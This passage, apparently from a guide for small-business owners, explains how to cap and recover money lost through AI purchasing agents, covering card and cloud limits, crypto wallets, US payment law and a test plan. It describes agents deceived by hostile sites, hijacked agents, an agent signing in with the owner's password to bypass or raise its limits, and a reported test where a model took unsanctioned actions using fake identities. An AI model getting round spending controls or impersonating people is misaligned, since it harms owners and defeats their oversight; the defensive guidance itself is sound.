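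A few merchants are adding their own limits. On October 21, 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which it planned to launch within a month. Each agent gets a profile inside the customer's account and never receives the card number. Its purchases appear separately. The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit, and can switch the profile off at any time. Walmart compared this to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card" (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*).

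Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as example limits but, as Rijo notes, doesn't say whether they apply per order, per day or per month. A $200 monthly limit would cap the toner company's loss at $200, while a $200 limit on each order would allow ten orders totaling $2,000. Until Walmart clarifies this, the owner should store a card whose own monthly limit is low enough.

The profile also works only if the agent uses it. An agent that still has the owner's Walmart password could sign in as the owner and avoid the limit, or perhaps raise it. The owner should change the password after linking the profile.

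Separate merchant limits don't enforce a single overall budget. If five shops each allow the agent $200 a month, it can spend $1,000 a month across them. Other retailers may offer no such limit. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks third-party agents, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding separately whether and how to let agents in.

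### Bills that arrive later

Cloud providers bill for usage afterwards, so a card limit may come too late. A budget set with the provider may not prevent a large bill either. heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs* contrasts ordinary cost tools, which report and warn, with Google's newer spend caps, which pause traffic when a project reaches its limit. (A project is a group of cloud services that a customer manages and pays for together.)

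According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each of these caps covers a single service in a single project and leaves out subscriptions. An agent with permission to start another service or project could therefore run up charges outside the cap. Enforcement also takes time, and the customer owes any charges that build up in the meantime. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

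Google says in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the delay for the monthly caps on its Gemini models is about ten minutes. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would have added more than $8,300 in that time, though a cap would still have prevented most of the loss.

Deleting the agent's keys may not stop the charges immediately. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported charges rising by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key. Some of that increase may have come from earlier usage that appeared late on the bill.

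A company can also have its software turn off billing when costs reach a budget. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that this shuts down every service in the project, and that costs take time to register here too. The toner company should give the agent its own project so that a shutdown doesn't take the company's website offline. The agent should not have permission to lift the cap, create projects or turn billing back on.

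Trade credit creates a similar gap without any software. If the furniture supplier ships first and expects payment in 30 days, an agent that can order on the company's account can create a debt without using a card or bank account. The bookkeeper can refuse to pay an invoice that doesn't match a purchase order, but the chairs will already have been delivered. The owner can ask the supplier to lower the account's credit limit and accept orders only from named people. If the agent needs to order from that supplier, it can use a separate account that requires payment by card.

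An agent might also apply for new credit, such as a store account or an installment loan at checkout. It would need details like the company's tax number or the owner's date of birth and Social Security number, which a purchasing agent rarely has a reason to hold. In the United States, an owner can freeze their personal credit file for free, which makes it harder to open accounts in their name, though lenders that don't check that file could still approve an application.

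### Cryptocurrency wallets

An agent with the key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can send everything in it to anyone. A company that buys only office supplies can avoid this by giving its agent no wallet. The agent could still create a wallet without anybody's permission and fund it with its card, so the card should also block merchants that sell cryptocurrency.

For agents that do need a wallet, Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to enforce a limit outside the agent. One is an allowance, where the owner keeps the tokens in a separate wallet and lets the agent's wallet move up to, say, $200 of them. The program that runs the token rejects anything above that amount. An ordinary allowance doesn't refill, which suits a single task, but it doesn't restrict who receives the money.

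A programmable wallet offers finer control. It is a program on the blockchain that checks each payment against the owner's rules before the money moves. The rules can limit how often the agent pays and how much it spends in total. They hold only if changing them requires a different key that the agent can't reach.

Spending limits matter especially for x402, a system in which a website responds to an agent's request with a price and the agent automatically pays in tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, warns that a dishonest site could quote an inflated price or send the agent through a loop of pages that each charge a small amount. Without a spending limit, the agent would keep paying these charges.

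Stantchev's remedy is a program that checks every payment before the agent signs it. It sets a maximum for each payment, for the total over the past 24 hours and for each site. This should limit how much a deceived agent can spend. But the program is part of the agent's own software, so a hijacker who controls that software could bypass it. An allowance or a small wallet balance would still limit the loss.

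Owners should check that a promised safeguard is already available. Mao and colleagues found that the crypto company OKX had announced a payment system for agents, but its documents still described escrow as forthcoming. Escrow holds the money until delivery. Without it, a seller can receive a valid payment and deliver nothing.

### People who can pay for the agent

An agent with no access to the main account can still ask someone with access to make a payment. If the bookkeeper pays a $900 invoice because the AI purchasing agent asked, the bank receives a normal instruction from an authorized employee, so the agent's own limits don't apply. The bookkeeper is a human version of the confused deputy, using legitimate authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

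Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test. The model used fake identities to submit malicious code, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). This was a hacking exercise, not a request for money, but an owner shouldn't assume that an agent will always identify itself honestly.

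The agent should send messages from an address that clearly belongs to it and have no access to the owner's or any employee's mailbox. Staff can then follow the rule that a message from the agent is never enough to release a payment. They should look for the purchase order themselves, or ask the owner in person or on a known number. The same rule has to cover urgent messages that appear to come from the owner, because a hijacker would most want to send those.

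A voice agent could phone the bank's call center and answer security questions with details from the company's files. The owner can ask whether the bank will add a spoken password to the account and, if so, keep that password off any system the agent can read. The owner can also tell the bank that no software may give instructions by phone, and should tell suppliers that accept phone orders the same.

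### Several agents with separate caps

If the toner company adds one agent for travel and another for advertising, each with a $2,000 monthly cap, the three agents can spend $6,000 a month between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents working together could divide a plan so that each stays within its own rules. They add that reputation scores and deposits may provide warning signs but don't make the combined result acceptable.

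Agents can cause this problem without cooperating. Three agents built on the same model may all be deceived by the same web page on the same day, or each may notice that the printer is low and order a $180 cartridge, for a total of $540. They can also stay under an approval threshold more easily when each agent's spending is counted separately.

The company needs a limit on the group as well as on each agent. With Stripe, it could put all three agents' cards under one cardholder with a $2,500 monthly limit and cap each card at $1,000. A single compromised agent could then spend at most $1,000 in approved purchases, leaving $1,500 for the others. If the cards come from different issuers, no issuer can apply a joint limit, but the company can fund all the cards from one account with a small balance.

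The group limit is much less effective if an agent can create more agents, open accounts or pay another agent whose limit is higher. KPMG treats it as a warning sign when several accounts are opened quickly with the same key, or when money moves in circles between agents. The simplest rule for a small company is that only the owner may add or fund agents, and that agents may not pay each other.

### What a payment limit cannot contain

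Even with a spending cap of zero, an agent can do serious harm by sending the customer list to a competitor, deleting the company's files or agreeing to a bad contract.

A payment can also leak data. In x402, each request to pay carries the address of the item, a description and a reason, and these reach the seller and a payment service before any money moves. Stantchev explains that a dishonest site could tell the agent to put personal information in those fields. A low spending limit wouldn't prevent this, because even a one-cent payment can carry a Social Security number.

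Stantchev built a filter that removes personal information from the fields and tested it on 2,000 artificial payment records. With the recommended settings, 97% of what the filter flagged was personal information. Its combined accuracy score (an F1 of 0.898) implies that it found about 83% of the personal information in the records. Names were hardest to catch when they appeared inside web addresses. Results on real payments could be better or worse.

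A filter that misses one item in six is useful as a backup, but it isn't reliable enough to justify giving the agent sensitive data. The toner company's agent needs a delivery address, a list of supplies and a way to pay. It can do its job without customer records, payroll files or the owner's tax returns, and it can't leak them if it has never had access to them.

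## Working out who bears the loss and what can be recovered

Payment limits cap how much a compromised agent can send, and some of that money may be recoverable. How much depends on whose account it came from, how it was sent, who started the payment and how soon the owner reported it. The owner of a stolen credit card number may recover all of the $900 a thief spends with it online, while a company whose agent sends $900 from its bank account to a scammer may recover nothing. Owners can therefore set tighter limits where recovery is least likely.

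### Personal bank accounts and debit cards

Suppose the toner company's owner also has an agent at home that buys groceries with a personal debit card. Regulation E, a US federal rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers electronic payments from accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a payment as unauthorized if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

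The customer's share of an unauthorized loss depends on how quickly they report it, according to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations:

- A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50.
- A customer who reports it later owes at most $500.
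- A customer who doesn't report a payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it may also have to cover later payments, with no fixed maximum, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

Suppose a thief copies the home agent's card details and takes $200 in the two business days after the owner learns of the theft, then another $700 before the owner calls the bank. The owner could be liable for $50 of the $200 and all of the $700, but the rule caps that $750 total at $500. If the owner had called within the two days, the cap would have been $50.

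A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, even a customer who wrote the PIN on the card keeps this protection, and a bank can't remove it by contract. The bank must also start investigating promptly, without waiting for the customer to contact the merchant.

The protection is much weaker when the customer gave someone access. If a customer hands a card to a relative or coworker who then spends more than agreed, the customer is "fully liable" under the commentary until they tell the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An agent that spends $300 on groceries instead of $100 is much like that relative. An owner who stops trusting an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as switch the agent off.

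UK and EU rules also protect customers against unauthorized payments, but carelessness matters more there. According to BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules*, the usual standard is that the provider must refund the customer unless it can prove the customer was grossly negligent. A bank might argue that leaving a password where an agent could read it was grossly negligent. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many people and very small businesses that scammers trick into sending money. It is uncertain whether this requirement covers a payment by a deceived agent.

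### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. Regulation Z counts fewer payments as unauthorized than Regulation E does, because "apparent" authority is enough to authorize a payment. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that the agent is allowed to act. As with debit cards, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable if that person goes beyond what the cardholder allowed.

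If an outsider steals the card number and uses it to order goods online, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50, because the issuer had no way to identify who was using the card. The Truth in Lending Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, also requires the issuer to prove that the conditions for charging the cardholder are met.

Consumers can also withhold payment from the card issuer over a dispute with a merchant. If a fake shop takes $140 from the home agent and sends nothing, the owner can withhold the unpaid part of that charge after trying to settle with the shop. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. This right doesn't help if the shop delivers what the agent ordered and the owner doesn't want it.

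The $50 limit also protects companies that hold credit cards, but if an issuer provides 10 or more cards for a company's employees, the issuer and the company can agree to drop the limit. An issuer can't use this exception for a business with only three employees. The rule doesn't address cards used by software, so an owner who creates many single-use credit cards for an agent should ask whether the issuer counts them toward the 10. The right to withhold payment in a merchant dispute covers only consumer purchases.

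A company's prepaid card, such as one that draws on a Stripe balance, generally falls outside both regulations because the account isn't personal and the card doesn't extend credit. Recovery then depends on the issuer's contract and the card network's rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that the major networks voluntarily go further than federal law by offering zero liability for unauthorized transactions and extra rights to dispute charges. The association also warns that agents seeking lower prices may choose newer payment systems that lack these protections, such as those based on dollar-linked crypto tokens.

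### Transfers from a company's bank account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wires and other payments that a company instructs its bank to send. It gives the company much less protection than a consumer gets.

Under New York's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), a company is bound by a payment that it authorized or that someone made with legal authority to act for it. It can also be bound by a payment that nobody authorized if the company and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code, and the bank followed it in good faith. If a hijacker uses the agent's login to send $900 to a stranger, and the login passes every check, the company will usually bear the loss.

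The New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* contains a narrow exception, which applies only if the company proves that the payment wasn't caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got access or security information from a source it controlled. It doesn't matter whether the company was at fault. If a thief copied the password from the agent's files, the exception wouldn't apply, because the password came from a source the company controlled. It might apply if the password leaked from the bank.

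An owner can improve this position in advance by giving the bank recorded instructions about which payments to accept. The bank has to follow them as long as they don't conflict with the account agreement and arrive in time for the bank to act. If the toner company has told its bank that the agent's login may pay only the furniture supplier, and the bank pays a scammer instead, the company has a much stronger claim.

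The company should also be careful about refusing security features. If the bank offers a reasonable procedure, such as dual approval, and the company chooses a weaker one and agrees to be bound by it, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable. A company that turns down dual approval to save time can therefore lose its best argument, that the procedure was unreasonable.

The New York State Senate's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* requires the bank to refund, with interest, a payment that doesn't bind the company. According to the official comment, reproduced by Justia, a customer who takes more than 90 days to report the payment loses only the interest. But other deadlines may apply, and a quick report gives the bank a better chance of finding the money before the recipient moves it.

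### Returning an ACH payment

When someone pulls money from an account without authorization, the time to return it depends on whether the account is personal. Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims* gives these deadlines:

| | Personal account | Company account |
|---|---|---|
| Bank returns the debit | By the opening of business on the banking day after the 60th day from settlement | By the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement |
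| Bank makes a later claim against the collecting bank | Within two years of settlement, or for any debit in the first 95 days of a series | Within one year of settlement |

If a false $900 debit settles on the toner company's account on a Monday, the return has to reach the collecting bank by the opening of business on Wednesday. The owner has until Tuesday at the latest to tell the company's bank, whose cut-off may be earlier. After that, the company's bank can still make a claim, but the collecting bank may answer that the company authorized the debit. If the agent agreed to it, a record may support that answer.

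For consumers, the deadline for returning a debit differs from the one that determines who bears the loss. Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* gives the example of a gym that debits a customer $50 a month from January to June without authorization. The customer doesn't look at any statements until July 5. Under Regulation E, the bank owes the customer $150 for January to March, and the customer can be liable for the other $150. But the bank can return only the May and June debits through ACH, because the others had settled more than 60 days earlier.

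Payments that the company sends are harder to recover. According to Nacha, a US payments association, a sender can reverse an ACH payment only if it was a duplicate or had the wrong recipient, amount or date, and only within five banking days of settlement. If the agent sends the furniture supplier $910 instead of $190, the company can use this process. The process fits a payment to a scammer less well, because the agent sent the intended amount to the account it meant to pay. Nacha explains that the recipient's bank can send back a reversal that breaks these rules.

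The company's bank can instead ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Under Nacha's rules, the recipient's bank must answer within 10 banking days, but it doesn't have to agree, and a scammer may have emptied the account by then.

### How the rules apply to a compromised agent

No US rule described here mentions AI agents, so the table shows likely results, not settled law.

| What happened | Personal account or debit card | Credit card | Company bank transfer |
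|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deceived the agent into paying | Probably the owner's loss | Probably the owner's loss, unless a dispute with the merchant succeeds | The company's loss |
| Someone hijacked the agent | Good case for a refund | Good case for a refund | Usually the company's loss |
| Someone stole the agent's credentials | Refund, less up to $50 or $500 if the owner reports in time | Full refund of online charges | The company's loss, if the thief got them from the company |
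| The agent pursued its own aims | The owner's loss until the bank knows the agent's authority has ended | The owner's loss until the issuer knows | The company's loss |

Who bears the loss from a deception can depend on who starts the payment. Suppose a scammer tricks the home agent into revealing the debit card number and then shops with it. Those payments should count as unauthorized, because the scammer started them with details obtained by fraud. If the scammer instead persuades the agent to send the $900 itself, the deception is much the same, but the owner has a far weaker claim because the payment comes from a program the owner chose to trust with the account.

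The best support for a refund after an agent is hijacked is a CFPB example in which a thief hacks into a customer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to move money. The bureau counts that payment as unauthorized even though the customer set up the wallet. A hijacked agent is similar, but the bank sees a valid login and may assume that the agent made a mistake. Records that show when and how an outsider took control would help the owner.

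### Where lawyers disagree

The law firm Goodwin considers the question of whether the customer or the bank bears the loss "largely settled". Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that customers who share their credentials with anyone else, whether a person or an AI agent, have to bear the consequences. It makes exceptions for a customer who has already told the bank to stop and for a bank that has broken its own security procedures.

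Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they could bear far more of these losses. In his example, an agent uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The customer might argue that they never authorized the order, or that the agent's provider tricked them into handing over the card by promising this wouldn't happen. Lande also notes that Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. But a customer who ate the nuggets would have difficulty claiming that the payment was unauthorized, because they would have to show that they got no benefit from it.

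The commentary on relatives and coworkers supports Goodwin's view when an agent makes a mistake, since a software error isn't fraud and the bank paid what the agent requested. Lande's argument about trickery is more promising if the provider knowingly lied about what the agent could do. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would have to pay if Lande is right, is more cautious than Goodwin and says only that consumers "may be liable".

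Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court could decide that the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer started the payment. Or it could treat the company that provides the agent as the person to whom the customer gave access. Under either reading, the customer would probably bear the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

The customer may still have a claim against the agent's provider, and Goodwin sees this as the main unsettled question. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never specified a longer connection, but could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A company that builds and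 runs its own agent, as Mercury's customers do, may have no separate provider to claim against.

### What banks, card companies and officials said in 2026

On JPMorgan's October 13 earnings call, executives warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials took an unwanted action, according to EconoTimes. The warning is consistent with the commentary on shared access, but it doesn't settle who should ultimately pay. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that it isn't clear who must fix an agent's mistaken purchase, because "the rules here are not fully formed yet."

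Mercury makes a business responsible for its agent's card purchases, as it would be for an employee's. The business keeps its normal right to dispute charges, and Mercury handles card details stolen by "a genuine outside party" as fraud. That wording clearly covers a thief with a copied card number and excludes the company's own agent. It is less clear whether it covers a hijacked agent, where an outsider gives the orders but the company's agent makes the purchase. An owner should ask Mercury about this case before relying on a refund.

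Card networks have concentrated on proving what the user allowed. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer payments by agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. A company that follows these rules can avoid network penalties, but its customers can still bring claims against it. Mastercard's Agent Pay has a similar aim. Umoh asks who is responsible when an agent follows the rules but makes the wrong decision, but reports no answer from Mastercard.

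Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider to protect customers against incorrect purchases by AI. American Express executives hope the offer will lead to a shared industry standard, according to Payments Dive. Before choosing a card for this protection, an owner should check which agents and mistakes it covers, and whether it includes business cards.

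Regulators have provided little guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January that federal and most state regulators had issued nothing specific to payments by agents and had not indicated that they would soon. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a New York enforcement attorney arguing at The Clearing House's annual conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but this opinion doesn't change the rules.

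Many people who work on fraud share the attorney's view, but there is no consensus. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Faulkner, 2026) describes a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders by Faulkner's company, Darwinium. When an agent's transaction goes wrong, 39% would hold the AI provider responsible, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank.

### Disputing a charge on an agent's card

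A dispute asks the card network to take money back from the merchant. For a card issued through Stripe, the owner can do this in four steps:

1. Compare the final charge with the amount Stripe approved and the company's own order.
2. Create a dispute for the amount in question, with a reason and an explanation.
3. Submit the dispute. Stripe doesn't send it to the network until the owner does this.
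4. Watch for the result, which Stripe reports when the dispute's status changes.

The owner has 110 days from the day the transaction clears to submit the dispute. A draft that hasn't been submitted by then expires, and the company can lose the refund.

The reason given for a dispute has to match what went wrong. In Stripe's example of a $92 charge on a $75 approval, the dispute claims only the extra $17 and gives the lack of valid authorization as the reason. That reason wouldn't suit a $180 toner order that the agent placed within its limits, because Stripe approved the full amount. If the toner never arrived, the owner should give non-delivery as the reason. If the agent ordered the wrong cartridge, a return under the shop's refund policy is probably the only remedy.

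Stripe suggests that agents can find overcharges and file disputes automatically. As with freezing cards, something other than the purchasing agent should do this, and a person should check each claim.

A monthly review leaves plenty of time to dispute a card charge but far too little to return an unauthorized ACH debit from a company account. If the toner company's bank account accepts any debits, someone needs to check it every banking day.

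## Adding up the maximum loss and testing the set-up

The maximum loss is the most money that can leave the owner's accounts, with all limits applied, before someone stops the agent. The owner can calculate it in advance, but the total will be wrong if a limit doesn't work, so the owner also has to test each one.

### The finished set-up

The toner company's set-up now has five parts:

- The agent has a virtual card that draws on a prepaid balance of $500, with limits of $200 per purchase and $2,000 a month. Each week a person reviews the charges and then tops the balance back up to $500.
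- A separate bank account holds $400. It has no overdraft, and the bank blocks all ACH debits, wires and checks. A person sends ACH transfers from it, such as the $190 for the furniture supplier. The software vendor now collects its $150 from the main account, where the filter lists it.
- The agent's token can read the $400 account but can't send money from it.
- A person approves the first order from any new supplier.
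- The agent can't reach any other card, password or key.

The agent normally spends $1,630 a month, or about $375 a week, so $500 is usually enough.

If the company kept the $400 in a Stripe account, it could create the read-only token by granting only read permissions. According to Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, an agent needs only these to see balances, while sending money and adding a recipient each require a separate write permission.

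### The sum

For each path with a limit, the owner multiplies the limit by the number of limit periods that begin before someone stops the agent, including the one already under way. The owner then adds possible overshoot and the paths that have no limit:

```
maximum loss = (limit × periods + overshoot) for each path with a limit
             + everything within reach on each path without one
```

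Overshoot is money that leaves despite the limit, mostly because a merchant collects more than the issuer approved. According to Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment*, Visa lets most merchants outside the European Economic Area collect up to 15% more than the approved amount, and some up to 20%. Merchants sometimes exceed these percentages, but 20% is a reasonable margin to add for office suppliers. Charges that a merchant forces through without approval have no fixed ceiling, so the total is a planning figure that actual losses could exceed.

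If a path has no limit, the owner enters the money or credit available through it, such as a supplier's credit line. If that amount is also unlimited, as with a cloud account that has no spend cap, the total possible loss has no maximum until the owner adds a limit.

The owner should subtract nothing for refunds or disputes until the money is back for good.

Suppose the furniture supplier gives the company $1,500 of credit, and the bookkeeper can pay invoices of up to $1,000 in total before anyone else looks. The owner does the sum once at the start, and again after fixing what it shows:

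| Path | First sum | After fixes and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchases from the $500 balance, one period | $500 | $500 |
| Merchants collecting 20% more than approved | $100 | $100 |
| Debits and transfers from the separate account | $400 | $0 |
| Furniture ordered on credit | $1,500 | $0 |
| Invoices the bookkeeper pays at the agent's request | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$3,500** | **$600** |

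The first sum includes the full $400 because nobody has tested the debit block or the token yet. A control should reduce the total only after it passes its test. To remove the other two amounts, the owner closes the credit account and starts releasing every transfer the bookkeeper prepares. The zero for the bookkeeper is the least certain figure in the table because it relies on the owner noticing a false invoice. A cautious owner would keep the $1,000 in the total and plan for $1,600.

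The $500 counts once because a person reviews the charges before each refill. But if a compromised agent orders unneeded toner from the usual shop, the charges may look normal, and the reviewer may refill the balance. The loss could then reach two balances plus overshoot, or $1,200.

For comparison, suppose the owner had given the agent their own card and banking password. The card has a $10,000 limit, the main account holds $40,000, the savings account holds $60,000, and the overdraft allows another $5,000. The maximum loss would be $115,000 before any overshoot, about 190 times the $600. The bank's daily transfer limits might slow the loss, but the agent may be able to raise them with the owner's login. The debit block doesn't reduce this total either, because the agent could send the money itself or switch off the block.

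### Choosing a limit period

An agent with a $2,000 monthly limit can spend $4,000 within hours by using the full limit just before the month ends and again just after it resets. The total rises to $4,800 if every merchant then collects 20% more than the issuer approved. A burst of orders that arrived before the issuer updated its spending total could add more.

For a limit that resets on fixed dates, the owner can work out the most times an agent could spend the full limit by dividing the time it might run by the length of the period, rounding up and adding one. If an agent runs for 60 hours over a weekend with a daily limit, 60 ÷ 24 is 2.5, which rounds up to three, so the agent could spend the full limit four times. For a rolling limit, which always covers the most recent hours or days, the owner rounds down before adding one, so the same weekend gives three.

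This table shows the most an agent could spend under different limits, before overshoot:

| Limit | Stopped within 12 hours | Within 60 hours | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per calendar month | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $2,000 per rolling 30 days | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $400 per calendar day | $800 | $1,600 | $11,600 |
| $400 per day and $2,000 per month | $800 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
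| $500 over the card's lifetime | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $500 balance that refills automatically each week | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $500 balance with no refill until a person finds the problem | $500 | $500 | $500 |

A daily limit works well if someone will notice a problem within a day or two. On its own, it is the worst choice for an agent that nobody watches, because the allowance resets every day. Adding a monthly limit fixes this.

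A lifetime limit gives the firmest cap on approvals but takes the most work. At $1,630 a month, the toner company would use up a $500 card about every nine days, and someone would have to create a new one. The prepaid balance gives the same protection without replacing the card, as long as the person who refills it reviews the charges. The toner company uses the balance as its main limit and keeps the $2,000 monthly limit in case the reviews fail.

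The way an issuer counts periods can also change the maximum loss. Lithic issues cards for other businesses, and its *Spend Limits* documentation says that a "monthly" limit looks back only about 25 days. An agent with a $2,000 monthly limit could therefore spend about $30,000 in a year, not $24,000. Lithic's newer controls, described in *Velocity Limit Rules*, offer a rolling window of up to about 31 days and can also cap the number of purchases.

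A new card may get a full allowance for a partial period. At Mesh Payments, which provides company cards, a weekly card created on a Wednesday refills the following Monday. A card with a $500 weekly limit could therefore pay out $1,000 in its first six days.

Changing a limit can also start a new period. American Express' *How are the limits and controls I set on my Employee Card* gives the example of a business that has spent $400 of a virtual card's $500 monthly limit and then raises the limit to $1,000. The count restarts, so spending that month can reach $1,400. To account for this, the owner can either count each change as another period when adding up the maximum loss, or choose the option that never resets and leave the limit unchanged.

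Freezing a card is a safer way to stop it than setting its limit to zero. Under Lithic's older card limits, zero means no limit, while under its newer rules zero blocks every purchase.

### The test plan

The owner can run most of these tests in the issuer's test mode and the rest on the company's own accounts with small amounts. A person should run them without help from the purchasing agent.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
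|---|---|---|
| Order for $201 | Issuer declines it because of the spending controls | The card has no $200 limit, or someone entered the amount in the wrong unit |
| Purchase in a barred category, such as jewelry | Issuer declines it because of the spending controls | The owner may have capped spending in some categories without blocking the others |
| $5 debit from an unlisted company | Bank refuses it and the balance doesn't change | The block is off, covers a different account or pays by default |
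| Request to raise the card's limit, using the agent's own token | Permission error, and the limit stays the same | The agent controls its own limit, so the card's figures in the sum are wrong |
| $10 purchase while the approval server is off | Issuer declines it because of a timeout | Purchases skip the server's checks during an outage |
| Freeze, timed from the alarm to the first declined purchase | Card stops within the time the sum assumes | The agent has longer to spend than the owner planned for |
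| Capture of $240 on a $200 approval | Charge goes through | A refusal would be good news, because it means the issuer limits overshoot |

Each test of a refusal needs a matching purchase that should succeed. If the card refuses a $199 order as well as a $201 order, it may be declining everything, so the refusals don't show that the $200 limit works.

Stripe's *Testing Issuing* explains how to simulate purchases in a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves. The owner creates a test card, adds test funds and clicks "Create test purchase". The sandbox can also simulate a forced charge or a capture above the approved amount. A sandbox test doesn't prove that the live card has the same settings, so the owner should repeat the most important tests with real money. For example, the owner could create a live card with a $5 limit and try to place a $6 order. Using a separate card is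 better than temporarily changing the limit on the agent's card, since some issuers restart the spending count when a limit changes.

#### Purchases over the limit

The owner should check why a purchase failed as well as whether it failed. Stripe records a reason for each decision. If a $201 order fails with "insufficient_funds", the low balance stopped it and the $200 limit is still untested, so the owner should add test funds and try again. An approved purchase with the reason "card_active" is more worrying, because it means Stripe approved the charge under its default settings and the business has configured neither spending controls nor an approval server.

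To test the monthly limit, the owner can place ten $200 orders and then an eleventh, waiting more than 30 seconds between orders so that Stripe's total has time to update. Stripe doesn't always record a declined purchase, so the owner should write down the time, card and merchant for each attempt.

#### Debits from an unlisted company

To test the block, the owner could use their own account at another bank to start a $5 pull from the company's $400 account. If the company's bank offers a sandbox, the owner can simulate the debit instead. Column, a US bank that software companies build on, offers such a simulation. Its *Receive an ACH Debit* notes that the simulation processes incoming transfers only once an hour, so a tester who checks after five minutes may wrongly conclude that the block worked.

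The amount shouldn't be too small, because a few cents could get through a working block. Lead Bank, another US bank, still allows microdeposits, the tiny transfers companies use to verify an account, when a customer blocks debits. It also accepts all debits unless someone changes the settings, so an owner who assumes a new account is protected would fail this test.

The bank's record should show that it refused the test debit. Increase, a company that provides bank accounts through software, distinguishes "declined" debits from "returned" ones in its *Inbound ACH Transfers* documentation. A returned debit was accepted first, so money left the account for a time. Increase also lists insufficient funds as a reason for declining a debit, so a test on an empty account can end in a decline even if the block is missing. Return codes for a blocked debit differ between banks. Increase uses R20 and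 Lead Bank uses R16, so an unfamiliar code alone doesn't mean the test failed.

#### The agent's own token

A person should send the request to raise the limit directly, using the token stored on the agent's computer. Asking the agent to raise its own limit would not reliably test the token's permissions, because a well-behaved model may refuse a change that the token allows. A hijacker would use the token without asking the model. The request should raise the limit by only $1, so that an unexpected success does little harm.

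The tester should use the same token to try creating a card, unfreezing one, adding a payment recipient and sending $1. For the read-only token, a request that waits for a person's approval also counts as a failure, because it shows that the token can start a payment and that only the approver can stop it.

#### An approval server that doesn't answer

The owner switches off the company's server and makes a $10 test purchase. The amount has to be within the card's limits and balance, because otherwise Stripe declines the purchase without contacting the server. After two seconds, Stripe should decline the purchase with the reason "webhook_timeout". If it approves the purchase with that reason, the owner needs to change the timeout setting.

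The owner should also test what happens when the server fails by sending an answer that Stripe can't read, which Stripe records as "webhook_error". Stripe's sandbox has a separate setting for the server's address, and a tester who forgets to set it may not be testing any server.

#### A timed freeze

For this test, someone other than the owner should raise the alarm without warning, preferably on an evening or weekend, and time how long it takes until the issuer declines a test purchase. Suppose the owner calculated the maximum loss assuming that someone would stop the agent within an hour, but the test takes 14 hours because only the owner knows the password. The calculation may then include too few limit periods. With a fixed daily limit, a 14-hour delay still spans at most two periods, but a delay of more than a day adds a third.

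The test should include trying to buy from a shop that has stored the card while the card is frozen. According to American Express' *What happens when I freeze my Card?*, a freeze still lets through subscriptions, digital wallet payments and some purchases at merchants with the card on file, and it ends automatically after seven days. According to Bank of Scotland's *Freeze your card or transactions*, its freeze also allows recurring payments and purchases for which a retailer doesn't ask the bank's approval. If the toner shop can still charge the frozen card, the owner has to cancel the card in an emergency rather than freeze it.

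The owner should also approve a test purchase before the freeze and capture it afterwards, to show staff that losses can continue after a freeze.

### The shutdown order

The owner should stop the agent first and investigate later. If the alarm turns out to be false, a freeze costs the company a late toner order. These steps start with whatever can lose money fastest:

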